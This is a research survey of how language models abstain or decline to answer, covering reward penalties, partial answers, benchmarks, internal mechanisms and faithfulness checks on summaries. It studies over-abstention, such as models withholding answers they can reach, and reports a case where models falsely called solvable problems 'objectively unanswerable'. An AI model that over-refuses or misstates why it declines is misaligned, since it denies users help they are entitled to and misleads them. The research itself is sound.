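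The researchers extended the method to individual steps in a solution. Deleting a doubtful step would leave the rest hard to follow, so they propose highlighting it instead. They had labels only for final answers, so one version used the confidence of the least certain step as the confidence of the whole solution. This encourages the model to give low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

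### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used a reward like TruthRL's but with an adjustable penalty λ for wrong answers. They called the method Reinforced Hesitation and trained a separate model for each value of λ.

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out which. With no penalty, the model got about 84% of puzzles right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves at most 3% wrong. Models with penalties from 1 to 5 abstained far more often on hard puzzles (about 60 to 95%) than on easy ones (about 5 to 10%).

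With λ = 10, an answer is worth giving only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. After about 80 training steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Plausibly, the model first learned to avoid answering, and only later learned which puzzles it could answer safely. Stopping at step 80 would have produced a nearly useless model, even though it could solve most of the puzzles it declined.

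With λ = 20, the model learned to abstain on everything. This may be hard to reverse with further training, because if every sampled reply is an abstention, they all get the same score and comparing them provides no signal for updating the model.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. The figures marked "about" follow from the other published rates.

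| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lost about one right answer per hundred problems. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered the rate of right answers by almost 25 points. A higher penalty therefore trades right answers for fewer errors and, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation, removing the last errors loses by far the most right answers per error removed.

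Some evidence suggests that Reinforced Hesitation also improves the curve. Mohamadi and colleagues compared it with a model trained to state its confidence, which they used to decide when the model should answer. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did. However, it needs a separately trained model for each penalty. When they trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. Wu and colleagues also had trouble getting a model to follow thresholds stated in prompts, so this is probably a general weakness of current training methods.

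Asking again can recover some of the lost answers. On the puzzles, the λ = 1 model reached 92.5% right when it was asked each question up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. Only 0.5% of puzzles remained unanswered, but errors rose to about 7%. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised the λ = 1 model to 90.3% right, with an average of 1.43 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the model with no penalty was slightly more accurate, at 91.05%, but used far more computation.

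### Keeping only the reliable parts of an answer

If two of the dozen claims in a biography are wrong, abstaining on the whole biography also loses the ten correct ones. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to leave out only what they are likely to get wrong.

The researchers first have the original model respond to each training prompt, then split the response into fragments, such as single facts or steps in a calculation. A larger model checks the fragments using a reference answer or, for biographies, the person's Wikipedia article. In biographies, the researchers delete each wrong fragment and keep the rest. In mathematics, medicine and code, where later steps may depend on earlier ones, they replace everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". They then fine-tune the original model on these shortened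 responses. To control how cautious the fine-tuned model is, they sample five responses per prompt and choose a better or worse one to shorten. Starting from worse responses produces a more cautious model.

The most cautious version of Llama 3 70B raised the share of fragments that were right from 51% to 87%, averaged over the four domains. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe it as keeping 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning, where completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. In absolute terms its completeness was only 25%. For every 100 fragments needed, these averages imply roughly the following:

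| Training | Right fragments | Wrong fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47 | 45 |
| Most cautious HALT model | 25 | 4 |

A reader could trust the HALT responses much more but would learn about half as much from them. Most of this change comes from trading completeness for correctness. HALT also improved the tradeoff slightly, beating the alternatives by an average of 4% across all settings on a score that combines the two. The alternatives included a method that either answers fully or abstains, so letting a model give part of an answer helps somewhat.

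Franzmeyer and colleagues also measured helpfulness more directly by having GPT-5 compare responses from a less cautious HALT model with those of the original model on 578 prompts. GPT-5 preferred HALT's biographies 66% of the time, but its responses in mathematics, medicine and code only 42 to 45% of the time. This makes sense because a biography is still useful after a doubtful date is removed, while an incomplete program may be useless.

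In a further experiment in mathematics, medicine and code, the researchers trained the model to mark doubtful fragments as "Uncertain" instead of deleting them. The unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's usual output, and the full responses, including the marked fragments, were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. So most of the loss in completeness came from deleting doubtful material, which a model can mark instead.

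The medical evidence in these studies comes from exam questions. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same tradeoff between errors and coverage on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and the tradeoff carried over to another set, MedQA. Exam questions have settled answers and usually supply the facts needed to reach them. A patient asking for advice often leaves out something important, but a good doctor may still offer a provisional opinion. None of these training studies measured how abstention affects such medical advice or legal advice. They also didn't test idea generation, where a bad suggestion does little damage and abstention could do the most harm.

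### How often truthfulness and helpfulness conflict

The methods above apply one reward to every question. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (ICML, 2026) argues that this is a mistake in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one. The paper finds that truthfulness and helpfulness agree on most training examples and conflict only in a small subset. Earlier methods were designed as if the two either always agreed or always conflicted.

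The method detects conflicts and adjusts the strength of training accordingly. It consistently improved truthfulness in tests on UltraFeedback, a collection of general user requests with rated responses, and on hallucination benchmarks. The paper reports a better balance between truthfulness and helpfulness than other methods achieve, though the method may still cause some loss of helpfulness.

Losses on SimpleQA are large even though truthfulness and helpfulness rarely conflict, because SimpleQA consists largely of questions that models struggle to answer. On such questions, a developer must choose between a guess and no answer. When someone wants help rewording an email, the truthful response is usually the helpful one too. The average loss from truthfulness training therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and results from hard factual benchmarks probably overstate the loss in everyday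 use.

### Training that makes models abstain too little

Developers can also err in the other direction. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the effects of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct solutions to maths problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In a manual check, about 87% of its changes worked.

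One problem describes a run of consecutive whole numbers with one erased. It gives the average of the rest and asks for the erased number, but no longer states where the run began. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and calculated an answer. That assumption is a fabrication, since neither the problem nor any general rule about such runs supports it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced how often models declined unanswerable problems, by more than 80% in the worst cases. After training, four models declined at most 2% of the new unsolvable problems. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% unsolvable problems in the data and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models then declined 73 to 90% of the unsolvable test problems.

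This lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most 3 points on MATH-500, at most 5 on GSM8K, and 3 to 10 on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition. Over-abstention can't explain the whole loss, because the 10-point drop occurred in the fourth model, which still declined only 1% of the unsolvable problems. The competition set has only 40 problems, so chance may explain some of the drop.

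The training also taught three of the models to decline 70 to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had also begun to decline answerable factual questions would have got the same score. The evidence that this training generalises well is therefore incomplete.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. For example, one question asks for a dog's dose of prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the models they were made from. The reasoning models often gave definite final answers even after expressing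 uncertainty in their working. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The models were mostly from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

The models were usually right to abstain when they did, so over-abstention was not the main problem on this benchmark. It has been the main problem in several models trained specifically to abstain.

Like Wen and colleagues, AbstentionBench counts expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so its scores don't separate a useful provisional answer from no answer. The distinction matters for MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient information, on which models almost never abstained. Some of their definite answers may have been reasonable diagnoses that only needed to be stated as probable.

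*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that preference training can also push a model's confidence in false answers above 95%, so that filters based on confidence let them through. The standard training objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, however wide the gap already is. Capping that gap removed up to 850 confident errors over 22,267 questions, a 35% reduction, without harming reasoning. Filters applied after training reduced such errors by at most 8.3% when they had to keep most answers. Capping the gap could lower the utility tax, since it makes errors easier to detect without making the model abstain more.

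*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) aimed to discourage both guessing on unanswerable questions and abstaining on answerable ones with a single reward. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, abstaining scores 0.3, with another 0.7 for correctly explaining what information is missing. The trained 3-billion-parameter model abstained much more often on unanswerable questions than the original model and still performed well on answerable ones.

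This reward scores a wrong guess above abstention on any question that has an answer, whereas TruthRL scores it below. Liang and colleagues' scheme suits problems where the only reason to abstain is that the prompt lacks necessary information. If a model didn't know someone's birthday, the scheme would encourage it to guess, which TruthRL discourages.

### Side effects on safety refusals

The abstentions above come from uncertainty or missing information. Over-refusal can instead come from safety training, when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. Rewarding more accurate confidence would do little to fix this.

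The two kinds of training can still interfere with each other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making models more factually accurate often weakened their refusal of harmful requests. They attribute this to parts of the network that encode information about both hallucination and refusal, which fits the overlap that Son and colleagues measured. They preserved safety refusals by separating the two sets of features during fine-tuning. Developers who measure only the total number of refusals could miss this effect, since a rise in abstention on uncertain questions can hide a fall in refusals of harmful requests.

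### Over-abstention when the evidence is sufficient

A model can also abstain when the documents it has contain the answer. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, describe why this happens in systems that search for evidence before answering. They divide the work between a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't.

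The generator can earn a reward more easily by abstaining when the evidence is insufficient than by answering when it is sufficient, because an answer must also be correct. If the training data contains too few difficult but answerable cases, the generator can learn to answer only when the evidence is clean and obvious.

Park and colleagues counter this by adding irrelevant or loosely related documents to evidence that is already sufficient, and rewarding the generator only if it still finds the answer. Trained this way, their system averaged 42.3% exact matches with the reference answers on seven benchmarks using Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 47.2%, compared with 45.6%.

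The researchers turned abstention off for these tests. The results therefore show that a model trained to abstain can still answer well when it has to, but not how often it would abstain unnecessarily if allowed to.

Their measure of sufficient evidence also matters for defeasible inference. During training, evidence counted as sufficient if a document contained the reference answer word for word, or if the generator's answer matched the reference answer. The second condition kept the reward from favouring abstention when the answer had to be inferred. For example, a generator that answers "Denver" from Maya's booking earns a reward if the reference answer is "Denver", even if no document says that she went there.

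## When a model abstains on conclusions it has already reached

Withholding right answers is easier to justify when a model abstains because it is unsure. A model might also abstain only because the prompt invites it to, and it would then withhold right answers without avoiding many errors. AbstentionBench measures how often models fail to abstain on unanswerable questions. Other researchers have studied the opposite failure, in which models abstain on questions they can answer.

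### Adding an "Unknown" option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 logic problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model reasons in writing before answering "True" or "False". The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third answer, although the facts settled every problem.

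Adding "Unknown" as an option to true/false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. The models abstained on 15 to 22% of the problems in FOLIO, which have short chains of reasoning in ordinary English, and on 39 to 69% of those in FLD, which are artificial and need up to 20 steps. But adding "Unknown" to four-option questions in science, medicine, general knowledge and logic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Relabelling the true/false answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the answer format doesn't explain the gap.

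The researchers next replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose it almost as often, with abstention rates within 6.2 points of the originals. In one response, a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

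The random-word result is weaker than it looks, because the instructions still told the models that a conclusion could be undetermined, and "cerulean" was the only answer that could have meant this. The wording may also explain why the four-option questions hardly changed. In a logic problem, "unknown" is a substantive answer. It means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so a model that fails to find a proof has some reason to choose it.

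The models also abstained more often on problems they would otherwise have got wrong. With "Unknown" as an option, their average results went from about 79% right and 21% wrong to 59.5% right, 6% wrong and 34.5% "Unknown". The option removed about 70% of the errors and a quarter of the right answers, which implies an AUROC of roughly 0.73, similar to that of the abstention methods described earlier. On separate problems where "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

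Lucky guesses could also account for much of the lost accuracy. A model that guesses between "True" and "False" is right half the time, so abstaining instead of guessing on 34.5% of the problems would lower accuracy by about 17 points, close to the observed drop of 19.8.

### Whether the models had the answers

To see whether the models could solve the problems they had abandoned, Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, against 50% by chance. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and α is the share it knows, then

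0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2,

so α is about 32%. This is an average over six combinations of model and dataset, which ranged from about 5% to 67%. The follow-up prompt also urged the models to pay more attention and told them that the problem could be reasoned out, so some of the recovery may come from a second, better-motivated attempt.

When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the models chose "objectively unanswerable" over "too difficult" in 94.6 to 100% of cases. Every problem was answerable, so this explanation was false, but it mostly restates the original answer. It could still mislead a user, who would have no reason to ask again after being told that a file doesn't settle the question.

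The researchers also checked whether the written reasoning had reached the right answer, using a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. For 40.6% of the abandoned problems, the classifier assigned the reasoning the correct label even though the final answer was "Unknown". For another 37.4%, it assigned the opposite label. That split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one, so the 40.6% figure doesn't measure how often a model solved a problem and then discarded the solution. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the repeated questions instead.

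In the two published examples, GPT-5.4-nano seems to have stopped short of the conclusion rather than discarded it. In one problem, Jack is either a human or a phone, and the facts imply that he is human, so he can't be an iPhone. The model wrote only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, which supports "unknown" rather than "false". In the other problem, the model proved "Kendra is presidential" in four steps when it had only two answer options. With "Unknown" as a third option, it wrote that no fact stated what the last step needed and stopped there, although it could have derived the missing fact in three steps.

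### The layer-by-layer probe and instruction tuning

A language model passes its internal state through a series of layers and converts the final state into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which words the model favours partway through. Ling and colleagues used it on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. These were the base model, a version with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example replies to requests), and a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The prompts asked for one word, PROVED or DISPROVED, with UNKNOWN as a third option in half the runs.

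Adding UNKNOWN as a possible answer raised its log-odds against the other answers mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The average rise in those layers was 13.9 in the instruction-tuned model, 4.7 in the base model and 0.63 in the reinforcement-learning model. Ling and colleagues infer that the late layers override an answer already present in the middle ones, and that instruction tuning is the main cause.

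The probe supports only part of this. It showed where UNKNOWN became more likely, but it didn't test whether the middle layers favoured the correct choice between PROVED and DISPROVED. The large rise after instruction tuning may also partly reflect better instruction-following, since any model that follows instructions well should make UNKNOWN much more likely once the prompt lists it as an allowed answer.

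A comparison of Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning gives more direct evidence. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention, adding 0.8 to 1.5 points of abstention on FLD for each point of accuracy gained. In the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, this side effect mostly disappeared. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards abstention equally whether a question is unanswerable or merely hard, so smaller models learn to abstain in both cases. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

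They also note that a partner company hosted the three commercial models, which performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not apply to the models people use.

All these problems are deductive, so the study shows that models lose inferences in general but doesn't show whether they lose default conclusions in particular. Under its labelling rules, "Unknown" would be the correct answer to whether Maya flew to Denver, because her booking neither proves nor disproves that she flew there.

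### Models that take any abstention option

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) studies models small enough to run on a phone and reports results that guessing can't explain. Many such models are distilled, meaning they are trained on a larger model's outputs, and they can lose the tendency to decline ambiguous questions. An obvious fix is to add examples of declining to the training data. Rath did this with SmolLM2-1.7B, then tested the model on four-option science questions, with and without a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct.

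| Training | Right, no fifth option | Right, fifth option offered | Chose fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuned, no examples of declining | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| 1% examples of declining | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 2% examples of declining | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| 5% examples of declining | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| 7% examples of declining | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |

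Most of the retrained models answered about as well as the original when they had no way to abstain. They had learned to choose an abstention option whenever one was available, which Rath calls abstention-option capture. This is clear evidence that abstention can fail to track uncertainty, at least in a very small model.

Matching each ambiguous example with an answerable twin helped only partly, as the model still chose the fifth option on 36% of the science questions. Preference training towards declining also caused capture. Training on examples in a mixture of formats didn't cause capture, but it didn't preserve the original model's useful abstentions. Distillation alone mostly didn't cause capture, but in the larger Phi-3.5-mini both distillation and ordinary fine-tuning did.

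Some small models already abstained heavily before any of this training. SmolLM2-360M chose the extra option to abstain on 93% of a harder set of science questions, but its accuracy fell by only 23 points, which is about the accuracy of random guessing among four options. We therefore can't tell from a high abstention rate how much knowledge a model is withholding unless we also know its accuracy without the option.

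### How far confidence explains abstention

In larger models, abstention does depend on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into four-option questions and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, now an old model. They recorded its confidence in each answer, then asked again with an option to abstain. This time they warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. Confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

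The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence only loosely. With abstention, its share of right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, while 13.4% of its answers were wrong and 56.6% were abstentions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the underlying answers stayed the same, the decisions to answer or abstain had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A fixed cutoff on the confidence scores would have lost far fewer right answers for the same reduction in errors.

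Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly, a technique called steering. They took the difference between its average activations when it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and when it only slightly preferred answering. Adding or subtracting this difference moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more, which implies that about half the extra answers were right. However, because the difference is based on the model's preference for answering over abstaining, it probably reflects a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

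### The internal mechanism of declining

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, declines questions about unfamiliar people. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and reported finding no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features caused this reply. Any user's question seems to activate these features, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

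The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model invented a sport. A similar failure can happen without intervention. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the model's default of declining without supplying the answer.

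A model could also wrongly decline to answer because it doesn't recognize a name. Maya's name is unfamiliar, but her booking supports an answer. For the model to answer, something in the file would have to stop it from declining, and these experiments didn't test whether anything does.

Before Anthropic's work, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features in other models that distinguish known from unknown entities (*Do I Know This Entity?*). The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that this small model uses some of the same features in English and Arabic. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this false answer, so the features seem to track familiarity rather than truth.

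Whether models normally rely on these features is less certain. The Anthropic interventions had to be much stronger than the activity that occurs naturally. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the published features in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Pushing the unknown-entity feature far beyond its natural range made the model abstain. But copying the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one reproduced only a small fraction of the usual difference in abstention. The model must therefore depend largely on something else when it declines. Che and Li didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their result doesn't refute the account of that model, but it weakens the case that a single feature controls abstention.

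In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. By "hallucination" they mean answering a question that the available information can't settle. They measured how much each part of a network favoured starting an answer over starting an abstention. The parts that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. So these models may not decline by default, although the two studies used different methods and could both be right.

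The models declined 32% of answerable questions and answered 30% of unanswerable ones. Amplifying the parts of the models that favour answering meant they declined only 21% of answerable questions but answered 42% of unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the separate contributions of these parts. It declined only 13% of answerable questions and made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. The models therefore contained information about answerability that didn't reach their output. But Nguyen and colleagues scored only the decision to answer, so some of the additional answers could still be wrong.

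### Tracing abstention to training examples

If fine-tuning teaches models when to abstain, researchers should be able to find the examples responsible. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. One example that favoured abstention was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one. One that worked against abstention was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a reply that compared them without expressing doubt.

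The researchers selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data in this way and retrained four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies worked much better. Training on replies rewritten to abstain made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and training on replies rewritten to answer made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

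Abstention increased most on the kinds of question used to select the examples, those with no known answer or a false premise. It increased much less on questions with missing context, and Luo and colleagues found no substantial loss of precision or general ability. The same method was less selective for safety refusals, where rewriting replies to refuse harmful requests also increased refusals of harmless ones. One model's score on a test of harmless requests fell from 0.52 to as little as 0.25.

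These results support the idea that the replies in fine-tuning data influence whether a model abstains. They don't show how to fix over-abstention, because the experiments mainly measured whether rewriting reduced abstention on questions that have no answer. A developer would also need to know whether rewriting restores answers to questions the model can solve.

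## How source-only standards classify reasonable inferences

A faithfulness check can also remove a default conclusion after a model has stated it. Developers often use these checks when a model summarises a document or answers from documents it has retrieved. A person or another model compares each sentence with the source and rejects any that the source doesn't support. In this setting, "hallucination" means output that is unfaithful to the source, whether or not it is true. Whether the check rejects "Maya flew to Denver" depends on what counts as support.

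Zhang, Feng and Zhou explain in *Averaging Bias* (2026) that, under the usual standard, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is, so one rejected inference can fail an otherwise accurate summary.

### The dispute over textual entailment

Computer scientists trying to test whether machines understand text found strict logical entailment, which allows no exceptions, hard to apply to ordinary language. In the mid-2000s, Ido Dagan and colleagues proposed that a text entails a claim if a typical reader, using common background knowledge, would infer that the claim is "most likely true" (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, 2019). By that definition, Maya's booking arguably entails that she flew to Denver.

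*Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005) argues that the definition should be more precise and limit how much world knowledge an inference may use, and that researchers should separate entailment from conventional and conversational implicature. Conventional implicature comes from the meaning of a particular word, as when "but" in "poor but honest" suggests a contrast. Conversational implicature comes from assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. "Some of the students passed" suggests that not all did, because a cooperative speaker would otherwise have said "all".

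Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that researchers shouldn't prescribe which inferences are allowed. He wanted annotation tasks that feel natural to untrained people, and systems that draw the inferences people draw in practice, including implicatures. One of his examples is a customer who writes that a music player regularly skips during playback. A company handling the complaint would like its software to conclude that the customer has set up the player and can hear music through it, even though someone else could have set it up.

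Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but they moved towards Manning's position. To build later datasets, they mostly asked large numbers of people for their natural judgements, with few rules. This works only if people tend to make the same inferences, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether they do. They collected about 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs, asking how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they checked whether the ratings for each pair clustered around one value or several.

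Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but 20% had a substantial second one. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. More context didn't reduce the disagreement. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.41 when people saw a sentence to 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph. The effort of reading longer passages may explain some of the increase, but the evidence for separate clusters didn't weaken with more context.

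The typical reader is therefore a usable standard for most of these inferences, but about one pair in five has no single typical reader. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a range of inference types, so that share could be quite different in ordinary summaries.

### Benign and questionable hallucinations

Faithfulness checks are usually stricter. Many reuse models trained on textual inference, but accept only sentences the models classify as entailed and reject those merely compatible with the source.

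In FaithBench, their 2024 benchmark of summaries, Bao and colleagues tried to account for additions that readers don't mind. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", annotators could choose two intermediate labels. A "benign" hallucination goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. The "questionable" label is for cases where the classification may depend on whom you ask.

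Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it. The share of hallucinated summaries depended heavily on which labels counted as hallucination, as these results for four of the ten models show.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 74% | 79% |
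| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 75% | 84% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had far fewer unwanted hallucinations than Phi-3-mini, but it did worse when benign ones were also counted. A developer who used the strictest count to choose between them would have picked Phi-3-mini, which made more real mistakes.

Bao and colleagues chose difficult samples, on which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed, so these rates don't describe ordinary summaries, even for models of that period. The percentages also imply only about 60 summaries per model.

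The annotators also found the intermediate labels hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. Most of the annotators were experts in hallucination detection. Their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and they had a second round to discuss their disagreements.

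Part of the problem is that "benign" combines a judgement about whether an addition is supported with one about whether a reader would welcome it. People who agree that an addition is supported may still disagree about whether a reader would welcome it.

### Circumstantial inference in conversations

Understanding a conversation depends even more on what people leave out. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined how GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, both now very old, summarized everyday chats. Two professional fact-checkers marked anything in the summaries that misrepresented the conversation or lacked support in it, and a linguist then sorted the errors by type.

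In one chat, Greg calls Betsy "honey", tells her he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She answers that she is working late too and that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Nobody in the chat calls him that, but most readers would draw the same conclusion.

Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, meaning that it rests on indirect evidence. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which cooperative speakers give the information their listeners need and no more. Greg and Betsy both know whose child Johnny is, so neither has a reason to mention it.

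About 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries were inferences of this kind, compared with 1% for BART, an earlier and much smaller model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained some inconsistency, and a large part of what the fact-checkers marked may have been sensible interpretation. The difference from BART suggests that a source-only standard can penalise models more for this kind of error as they get better at inferring what a text implies.

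The category also includes weaker guesses. In another chat, Peyton complains that Cameron hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter". Ferracane and colleagues consider this plausible, but Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner, or a son. The kindergarten makes the inference about Johnny much stronger. Labeling inferences as circumstantial identifies claims that need a closer look, but it doesn't separate default conclusions from guesses.

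Automatic detectors performed poorly on the newer models' summaries. An existing ChatGPT prompt had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of about 73% on the older models' summaries and 60% on the newer ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Ferracane and colleagues raised balanced accuracy on the newer models' summaries to 70% by using a separate prompt for each type of error and giving the detector a few examples. Their method was notably better at finding circumstantial inferences, so a developer could treat these inferences differently from other errors instead of deleting them all.

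### VeriGray's definitions

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement between annotators to unclear rules about outside knowledge. One widely used framework relies on what a "generic hearer" would accept, but real annotators differ in background and expertise. Their benchmark, VeriGray, uses logical definitions instead. Let D be the source document, E be world knowledge from outside the document, and s be a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬s means that s is false.

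| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s |

One further label covers sentences with no factual content, and another covers sentences whose label depends on how one reads them. Knowledge of language, including how people use it in context, belongs to D rather than E.

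The main example of an Out-Dependent sentence involves a passage about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the passage, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would find this fully supported, but other readers would have to look up what the jacket means.

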